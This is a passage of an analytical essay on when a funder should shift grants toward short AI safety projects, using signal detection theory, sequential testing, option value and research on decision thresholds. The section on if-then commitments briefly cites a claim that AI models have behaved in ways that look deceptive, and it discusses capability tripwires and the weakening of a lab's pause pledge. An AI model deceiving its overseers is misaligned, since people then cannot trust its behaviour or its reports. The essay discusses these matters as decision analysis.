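0.2 × 0.76 × 4L  <  0.11     so     L  <  0.18
```

This keeps the criterion at the value that is best for an immediate pivot. A late pivot is worth less, so the funder should raise the criterion slightly, but that increases the limit only to about 19 per cent.

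If quick work builds value steadily until the end of 2029, 39 months away, 18 per cent of that time is about seven months. The limit is tighter for three-year projects that are useful only when finished, because any that start after December 2026 will finish after the end of 2029.

The second reading also has to contain new information. If its errors correlate at 0.6 with those of the first, the combined d′ is 1.12, and waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than 6 per cent of the value, or about two months' worth. Next quarter's score on the same benchmark is probably a reading of this kind.

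Besides always deciding now or always waiting, the funder can pivot at once if the first reading is strong and otherwise wait for the second. The table compares the expected costs of these policies, using the best criterion for each and assuming the second reading is independent.

| Value lost by waiting (L) | Always decide now | Always wait | Pivot now on strong evidence, otherwise wait | Probability of S needed to pivot now |
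|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 22% |

When waiting destroys 20 per cent of the value, always waiting is slightly worse than deciding now, but the mixed rule is better than both. Under the mixed rule, the funder pivots at once in 52 per cent of S cases and 17 per cent of N cases, so about half of the S cases avoid the delay. A funder who gives S a 25 per cent probability should pivot if this is the last chance to decide, but should wait if a good second reading is coming.

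The funder can also reduce the loss from waiting, for example by drafting the call for proposals and lining up reviewers for the three-year projects now. If that cuts the loss from 20 to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls by about 0.02, which is worth nearly $60,000 at the exchange rate from Cook and Corlouer's model.

### Wald's two boundaries

During the Second World War, statisticians worked out the general theory of when to stop collecting evidence. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan for gathering cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose between two courses of action. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Sequential analysis*, the defining feature of the field is that the number of observations depends on the results.

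The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the readings as they arrive. If the product rises above an upper boundary, the tester acts, and if it falls below a lower one, the tester drops the idea. Between the boundaries, the tester takes another reading. Wald let the tester choose the acceptable error rates, which set the boundaries approximately:

```
upper boundary  =  (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate
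lower boundary  =  miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)
```

With both error rates at 10 per cent, the boundaries are 9 and 1/9. Starting from a base rate of 20 per cent, the funder would pivot when the probability of S reached 69 per cent and give up on pivoting when it fell to 3 per cent.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. Suppose the funder gets an independent reading each quarter with a d′ of 0.5. To keep both error rates at 10 per cent, a test with a fixed number of readings would need 27, while Wald's test would need about 14 on average. Fourteen quarters is three and a half years, and the end of 2029 is only 13 quarters away. Wald's test has no deadline, so a funder who used these error rates would often still be testing when S came true.

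Boundaries based on expected losses avoid this problem. At each point the funder compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss after one more reading, including the price of the reading and the loss from delay. Suppose waiting reduces a pivot's value by 20 per cent and the reading is a study that costs $50,000, or about 0.02 in the units of the payoff matrix. The funder should then pivot at once if the probability of S is above 27 per cent, buy the study if it is between 8 and 27 per cent, and keep the ten-year projects without further study if it is below 8 per cent.

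If the reading is free, the lower boundary disappears, because a funder who plans to keep the ten-year projects loses nothing by looking at it. The upper boundary moves down as delay becomes more damaging. When no further reading can arrive in time, the two boundaries merge into a single threshold.

### When progress changes speed

Wald's test assumes that the same state produces all the readings. But AI progress may be slow for some years and then speed up, as METR's time horizons seem to have done around 2024. If it does, the funder can learn little about the current rate from old readings, and averaging them with new ones hides the change.

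The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule for this problem in 1954, called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. He was thinking of factories, where a machine that has been making good parts may start making bad ones. The inspector keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, never lets it fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold:

```
new total  =  the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(likelihood ratio of the new reading))
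```

The likelihood ratio here compares fast progress with slow progress. In this invented example, each quarterly reading has a d′ of 1, and the threshold is 2.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(likelihood ratio) | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The alarm comes in the sixth quarter. Without the floor at zero, the total would be only 1.0, because the two slow quarters at the start would still count against the four that followed.

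A high threshold leads to long delays, and a low one makes the inspector "trigger-happy", in the words of *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average reading rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation, a change too small to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it much sooner but also raised a false alarm at the 112th observation.

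Someone with no idea when the change might come cannot calculate the probability of a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the usual substitute is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The table shows roughly how long CUSUM, using quarterly readings, takes to detect a change that has just happened.

| d′ of each reading | One false alarm every 5 years | One false alarm every 10 years |
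|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 13 months |

Halving the number of false alarms lengthens the delay by between a third and a half. This proportional increase shrinks as false alarms get rarer, because delay grows, in the limit, with the logarithm of the time between them, as Xie and colleagues show. But with a d′ of 0.5, even the rule that allows more false alarms has a delay of half the 39 months before the end of 2029.

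A CUSUM alarm also doesn't tell the funder how probable S is. The funder needs the mathematician Albert Shiryaev's version to estimate that. It starts with a probability that the change will happen in each period, updates with every reading, and raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. In the small model of doubling rates, S had a probability of 33 per cent if progress was fast and 7 per cent if it was slow. The overall probability of S therefore passes the funder's 20 per cent threshold, and the funder should pivot, when the fast rate becomes more likely than not. If progress speeds up later than the model assumes, S becomes less likely and the funder should demand stronger evidence of the change before pivoting.

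CUSUM requires a description of how readings behave both before and after the change. Xie and colleagues describe versions that estimate the later behaviour from the data, which takes more computation. A harder problem for timelines is that the measurements themselves change. When METR adds longer tasks to its tests, the estimates can shift even if AI progress has not, and CUSUM would count that shift as evidence of a change in AI progress.

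### Option value

People who want to delay a decision often appeal to option value, the idea that acting now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to the irreversible development of wild land.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government can clear for farming now or later. Farmland has a known value, but the forest may turn out to contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest until the end is worth 320 if it contains this information and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. With even odds, a government that commits to preservation gets 190 on average, while one that waits to find out and then picks the better option gets 230.

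*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this kind of option value is never negative. It is measured by comparing waiting with the chance to learn to waiting without it. Someone who learns can still do whatever they would have done otherwise, so learning can't make them worse off on average. But clearing the forest today may still be better than waiting if early harvests are valuable enough. The OECD also points out that delay gains nothing if no information arrives.

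For the funder, cancelling the scholarships is like clearing the forest. Waiting protects against a false alarm that would be hard to undo, but it also leads to late hits and misses. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where acting early may waste unrecoverable money and delaying may allow irreversible warming. A funder who considers only the risk of acting too early will wait too long. If the pivot is easy to reverse, as Delaney argues most are, waiting protects against very little.

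Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does. This is mostly true of timelines, since METR will publish its next measurements whether or not the funder pivots. But a funder that pays for a few difficult new tests of AI research ability will learn something about S that it could not have learned by waiting.

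The cost of switching also affects when to change back. Suppose each switch costs 0.2, which matches the earlier $500,000 for notice pay and retraining. The funder should pivot when the probability of S rises above 24 per cent and go back only when it falls below 16 per cent. Between those figures it should keep its current projects. Forecasters such as Lifland have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later within two years, and a funder with a single threshold near 20 per cent might have paid to switch each time.

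### Moving part of the money

A funder who is unsure may want to divide the money between the two kinds of project. Whether that makes sense depends on how much each additional dollar achieves. If every dollar achieves as much as the last, dividing the money is never better than putting it all into the better kind of project. At a probability of S of 29 per cent, the three-year projects reduce risk by an average of 2.87 hundredths of a percentage point and the ten-year projects by 2.42, so each dollar left in the ten-year projects reduces risk slightly less than it would in the three-year projects.

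Returns usually diminish, because the funder supports the best applicants first. If results grow with the square root of spending, half the money achieves 71 per cent of what all of it would. In that case, at a probability of 20 per cent, either portfolio alone reduces risk by 2.60, and an equal split reduces it by 3.68. The best split then changes gradually with the evidence, so the single threshold becomes a series of thresholds, one for each step.

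| Share already in three-year projects | Move more if the probability of S is above |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 78% |

The first row is zero because the three-year projects do some good in N, and the best of them beat the weakest scholarships even if S is impossible. At 29 per cent, the funder should have about 58 per cent of its money in three-year projects. If the forecast then changes by a few points, the funder should move only a little money, so errors in the forecast affect the decision less. The funder can easily move money it hasn't yet promised, but not money for students halfway through a doctorate, so it makes sense to move the unpromised money first.

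Small funders have less reason to divide their money, because returns may diminish across the whole field without diminishing much within one funder's budget. If the field follows the table and already has 40 per cent of its money in quick work, a small funder should put everything into quick work once it thinks S is more than 10 per cent likely. If the field has 60 per cent in quick work, the threshold is 31 per cent. A small funder therefore needs to know how others divide their money, and it can hedge best by filling whichever gap is larger.

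Dividing the money also fails when projects have a minimum size. A testing team that can't afford enough computing power, for example, may achieve almost nothing. Suppose each programme needs $2 million for staff and equipment before it achieves anything, and every dollar after that is equally useful. After covering that minimum, the funder with $10 million has $8 million left for one programme or $3 million for each of two. At a probability of 20 per cent, splitting lowers the expected risk reduction from 2.60 to 1.95.

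People's time is even harder to divide than money, since someone who spends half the week on a doctorate and half on testing models may do both badly. But different people have different thresholds. On the formula from Ord's example, an engineer whose best quick project is worth 90 per cent as much as their best slow one should switch at a probability of 10 per cent. A student whose best quick project is worth a third as much as their doctorate should wait until the probability reaches 67 per cent. If both put the probability at 29 per cent, the engineer switches and the student stays, so the field pursues both kinds of work even though neither person splits their time.

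Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can choose how much land to develop, rather than all or nothing. A funder who moves a third of the money today keeps much of the option to stay with the scholarships, and loses less to delay than one who waits if S is true. When returns diminish, moving part of the money now can therefore be better than moving all of it or waiting.

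### Triggers fixed in advance

Waiting works only if the funder acts when the evidence arrives. Each new result may look slightly too weak, and another will always be due soon. One remedy is to decide beforehand what evidence will be enough to act on.

AI companies have tried this for a different decision: when to add safeguards to their models or stop developing them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", and the company delays the model if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must prevent users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the model. Karnofsky thought this would appeal both to people with short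 timelines, who would expect the safeguards soon, and to people with long ones, who would expect to pay for little except testing.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities as tripwires. One was the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, which is close to S. He looked for dangers with more than a trivial chance of doing over $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing over $10 billion. He thought companies should not wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before committing, since they weren't waiting for one before building larger models.

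His scheme sets a low threshold in two places. Most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself, so a company can leave a buffer by acting when a model seems to be getting close. He also suggested "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model passes those, no practical test can show that it is safe, and he argued that the company should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability. In signal detection terms, both rules accept more false alarms to avoid misses.

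These commitments govern what developers do with their models, not when a funder should change its portfolio. Safeguards have to be ready when the capability appears, so a warning some months ahead may be enough. But three-year projects have to start three years before S, when no model will be close to passing a limit eval for automating AI research, so a funder who waited for that tripwire would guarantee a miss. The funder's trigger has to rely on weaker and earlier evidence, such as a probability from named forecasters. Legislators face a milder version of this problem. As Transformer pointed out, if they start work only after a tripwire is crossed and need another 24 months, the law may come too late.

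Not all of these commitments lasted. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company moved from a binary trigger to more flexible responses, partly because an executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky advocated the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible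 Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic's reason amounts to a claim about the payoff matrix. If rivals continue anyway, a pause by one company prevents less harm, so a miss (failing to pause when it should) does less damage and the threshold should rise. That reasoning is sound, but Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and a company close to a trigger that would hurt its business has an obvious interest in concluding that the trigger was too strict. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the payoffs have really changed or the company is just reluctant to pause.

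A low threshold is probably easier to keep if crossing it requires only a small change. A company that has to stop all development at the first warning sign has more reason to abandon its threshold than one that only has to tighten its security.

A trigger can also be met without being informative. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers triggers someone might have written in 2020 and argues that AI models have since met or nearly met them, for example by behaving in ways that look deceptive. It concludes that companies should pause now. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would have signed such a list in 2020 and has since changed the threshold. But people who choose old triggers today already know which ones have been met, and some of those behaviours might have appeared by 2026 whether or not the models were dangerous. Whoever writes a trigger has to estimate how likely it is to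 be met in N before the result comes in.

A funder could write its trigger as a probability. If waiting destroys 20 per cent of a pivot's value, the funder might name three forecasters, agree to move the money at once if their average probability for S passes 28 per cent, and set a date for a second look, when 24 per cent would be enough. It should also list the facts that would justify changing those figures, such as a large increase in other funders' spending on quick work. Anthropic's worry about competitors wouldn't apply, because no rival gains when a charity moves its grants. Pressure to ignore the trigger would come from staff who have spent years building the scholarship programme and know the students.

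## Whether people shift their thresholds when costs change

A funder might ignore its own trigger because it is attached to an old programme. Psychologists have found a more general reason in people who have only small bonuses at stake. When the costs of the two errors change, people move their criterion in the right direction but usually stop well short of the optimum. Psychologists call this conservatism, and Green and Swets described it in their 1966 textbook.

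### Heights and dots

In *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, Healy and Kubovy (1977) showed people five-digit numbers and asked whether each one represented the height of a man or a woman. When the proportions of men and women changed, people moved their cutoff in the direction the theory predicts.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 319 people that measured how far they shifted their thresholds. On each trial, two squares appeared for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and participants said which had more. Sometimes a cue told them that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one, and sometimes that one side was three times as likely to be correct. β* is 3 in both cases, so the ideal shift is the same. The table gives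 median distances from the neutral criterion, in standard deviations.

| Cue | Actual shift | Best shift | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side pays three times as much | 0.19–0.30 | 0.67–0.74 | 28–41% |
| One side is three times as likely | 0.55–0.75 | 0.76–0.95 | 70–79% |

The likelier side was correct only 66 per cent of the time, so people moved slightly too far for that cue, given the true odds. But they got no feedback after each answer and had only the instructions to rely on. Maddox (2002), in *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization*, had already reported the same contrast, with people's criteria nearly optimal when base rates are unequal but clearly suboptimal when payoffs are unequal, even if the best criterion is the same in both cases.

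Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on funders. If the funder in the running example behaved like these participants, it would make about three-quarters of the optimal adjustment for the base rate and a third of the optimal adjustment for the cost ratio. These shortfalls shift the criterion in opposite directions, but the second is larger, so the criterion would be 1.08 instead of 0.5. The funder would then wait until S was 31 per cent likely and catch 47 per cent of S cases instead of 69. A funder who starts from somebody else's forecast, which already includes the base rate, would have only the second shortfall and would wait until S was 39 per cent likely.

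### Why people stop short

One explanation is that the payoff curve is flat near its peak, so small errors in the threshold reduce the payoff only slightly. Norton, Fleming and colleagues suggest that people adjust their threshold from trial to trial, and someone who adjusts by trial and error will stop when further gains become too small to notice. The next table shows how many points a person with a d′ of 1 earns when one answer is worth three points and the other is worth one.

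| Criterion | Points per trial | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.38 | 69% |
| A third of the way to the best | 1.49 | 68% |
| Best | 1.55 | 61% |

Moving a third of the way collects 60 per cent of the available gain.

The last column suggests a second explanation: people want to be right as well as earn points. They lose about one correct answer in a hundred over the first third of the move, and seven more over the rest. The funder in the running example faces the same conflict, since 64 per cent of its pivots under the best rule are false alarms.

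People shift their thresholds further for probabilities than for payoffs. The flatness of the expected-earnings curve can't explain this difference, because the curve has the same shape whether one side is three times as likely or pays three times as much. A wish to be right can explain it, because moving towards the likelier side produces more correct answers, while moving towards the better-paid side produces fewer.

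Experimenters have also tested both explanations with a simulated diagnosis game in which 140 students used the height of a bar to decide which of two fictitious diseases a patient had. One diagnosis paid three times as much as the other. After their answers, some students saw what a doctor who was always right would have earned. Others saw what the best rule, which sometimes gets the diagnosis wrong, would have earned. The second group did no better at first but ended up closer to the best criterion. Students also came closer when d′ was higher, which fits the first explanation because a higher d′ makes the payoff curve steeper. A wish to be right and a flat payoff curve both seem to play a part.

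People may also misjudge the probabilities and rewards themselves. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured how each person distorted probabilities and sums of money by having them choose between lotteries with prizes of up to $50. The same people then looked for a faint pattern in one of two places, with different probabilities and rewards for each. Their criteria were not close to optimal, even when Ackermann and Landy calculated the optimum from each person's own distorted values. The best predictor of a person's criterion was how steeply their subjective gain rose as the criterion moved away from the neutral point. Distortion therefore matters mostly because it changes how much people think they would gain by shifting their criterion.

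Ackermann and Landy dropped six people whose lottery choices their model couldn't handle. One of them had calculated the expected value of each lottery, roughly as a funder following the formulas would. Conservatism describes people who choose by feel, so it may not apply to anyone who calculates this way.

Overrating the evidence has a similar effect. The best shift is ln(β*)/d′, so someone who believes d′ is 2 when it is really 1 will move only half as far as they should. A person who finds each new AI result decisive will give too little weight to both the base rate and the costs.

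### When the target is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that are almost never present. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and security officers too.

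Some of this increase is optimal under signal detection theory. Suppose an observer makes each kind of error 7 per cent of the time when half the bags contain a target, which implies a d′ of about 3. If the two errors were equally bad, that observer should miss 53 per cent of targets when only 1 per cent of bags contain one. Missing 30 per cent would be best if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, which seems too low a ratio for a bomb, the observer should not move the criterion at all.

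But a shifting criterion probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. People also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 per cent of trials and, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blamed lapses of attention. An observer who has stopped looking properly has worse evidence, which is a different problem from requiring too much evidence before reporting a target.

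Wolfe and his colleagues later tried several remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the trials. About half the students got 50 extra trials with a known target, scattered among 250 ordinary ones, and were shown the target after each response. The rest got 50 extra trials in one block, half of them with a target. Both methods improved detection of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. In later experiments, students searched for two kinds of target, and the benefit was larger for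 whichever kind appeared more often in the extra trials. The improvement seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and feedback alone didn't explain it.

Other remedies have had mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for finding rare targets reduces the effect. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases to the workload did no better than having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment that eliminated the effect by asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was there. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step that asked whether the chosen item was a target.

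A base rate of 20 per cent for S is much higher than 1 per cent, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to timelines, but the loss of attention might. A funder who reviews the evidence every quarter and changes nothing for three years may start skimming. Airport security agencies project fake weapons into X-ray images partly to keep screeners alert, but nobody has a known case of S to add to a funder's reading. The nearest substitute is to practise on forecasting questions that resolve within months. Since the probes helped mainly with targets that resembled them, skill at predicting benchmark scores may do little to help a funder judge when AI research will no longer need people.

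### One decision and little feedback

Participants in these experiments make hundreds of decisions, and in some experiments they learn after each one whether they were right. A funder decides whether to act on AI timeline evidence only once or a few times, and sees the base rate only as a number in a forecast. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* reports that people often underuse base rates given as numbers but respond better to ones they have experienced. In the dots experiment, though, participants who only read that one side was three times as likely still shifted their thresholds most of the way to the optimum.

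By 2030 the funder will know whether S was true, but it won't know what the other choice would have achieved. If it pivots and S comes true without a catastrophe, the tests it paid for may have prevented one or made no difference. A pivot can also change whether S comes true. If the funder moves money into policy work that helps bring about a slowdown, full automation may arrive after 2029, making a successful pivot look like a false alarm.

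In his 2025 forum post *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness*, Ulrik Horn describes a similar problem in personal emergencies. One of his examples is the year 2000 bug, which led some people to stockpile food or buy generators. Programmers spent the late 1990s fixing the bug, at a worldwide cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong on the day. The repairs may be the reason, but most people remember the bug as a false alarm.

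His example of successful early action is Gunnison, a small town in Colorado that barricaded its main roads and quarantined train passengers in 1918, while it still had almost no influenza. People could see that this was right because many towns that didn't do the same suffered badly. The funder's decision has no such comparison, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept its scholarships.

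### What a false alarm should teach

Horn argues that people learn from ordinary life to wait. Over the years they have thousands of experiences in which they ignore a warning and nothing happens, and hardly any in which waiting is a disaster. He is 80 to 90 per cent confident that this bias exists to a meaningful degree for many people, but takes no strong position on warning fatigue, because the research on it is mixed.

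A commenter replied that the false alarms were rightly training them to wait, because each one is evidence that the signal is noisy. The commenter also thought the calculation should include the downsides of acting early. Horn largely agreed, but said that tolerating many false alarms can still be the best policy when a miss could kill you, and that people slide from thinking signals are noisy to thinking waiting is usually safe.

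A false alarm is a reason to trust the next warning less, which lowers the probability of S the funder infers from that warning. A false alarm is not a reason to raise the probability threshold, which depends only on the costs. If waiting turned out fine, the state was N, so the outcome gives no information about the cost of waiting in S.

How much trust a forecaster should lose when an event doesn't happen depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose we are equally confident in a forecaster who gave an event a 20 per cent chance and a sceptic who gave it 5 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, our confidence in the forecaster should drop only from 50 to 46 per cent. If the forecaster had said 90 per cent, it should drop to about 10 per cent.

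Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses warnings that sending Ukraine new weapons could provoke a nuclear strike. Someone who began with even odds that the warnings were right should still give them a 48.5 per cent chance after three new weapons and no strike. That figure is consistent with a risk of about 2 per cent per weapon.

So the commenter is right about people who announce AGI for a particular year with near certainty. The failure of Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction rightly counted against his way of forecasting. But it is hardly evidence against someone who now gives S a 20 per cent probability, and that forecaster will lose little credibility if S doesn't happen. A forecaster who gives S 80 per cent can't treat its failure as a near miss, which is less comfortable for people with short timelines.

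### Writing the threshold down

Writing down the costs and the threshold before the evidence arrives, as a funder does when it sets a trigger, might counter some of these biases. Having one group judge the evidence and another judge the costs might also help.

Writing down the costs is probably not enough, since the participants who moved their thresholds only a third of the way could see the points for each side on the screen. A funder should therefore calculate the 20 per cent threshold and write it down too, so that nobody has to guess what threshold "four times as bad" implies.

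The dots experiment also compared payoff cues shown before the squares with cues shown after them. People shifted their thresholds about as far in both cases, and if anything slightly further when they learned the payoffs afterwards, though the data don't settle whether the order matters. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether fixing the costs first helps, and it showed no benefit. But people don't care which square has more dots, and a funder's staff may adjust the costs once they can see which way the evidence points.

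Sarlin and von Schweinitz's tests of preset thresholds on financial crises are better support for committing to a threshold early. However, they tested formulas rather than people who might want to protect a favourite programme.

Scurich and colleagues argue for separating the two judgements in airport security. They say that how many dangerous passengers to let through to spare harmless ones a search is a value judgement, which officials currently make implicitly. They built a spreadsheet with separate entries for the quality of the evidence, the base rate and the relative cost of the errors, and ran a workshop on the approach for American security officials in 2019. A funder could have different people fill in each entry. The experiments on pairs of searchers provide little evidence on whether this would work, because both people in a pair do the same job. Nobody seems to have tested the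 approach on decisions about strategy.

A third habit has some experimental support from the diagnosis game. Students did better when they could compare themselves with the best rule instead of with someone who was always right. A board reviewing a pivot in 2030 could do the same by asking whether the forecast was above the threshold at the time. If the forecast had been 30 per cent, a pivot would pass that review even if full automation was still years away, and a decision to keep the scholarships would fail it, however well the scholarship students had done.
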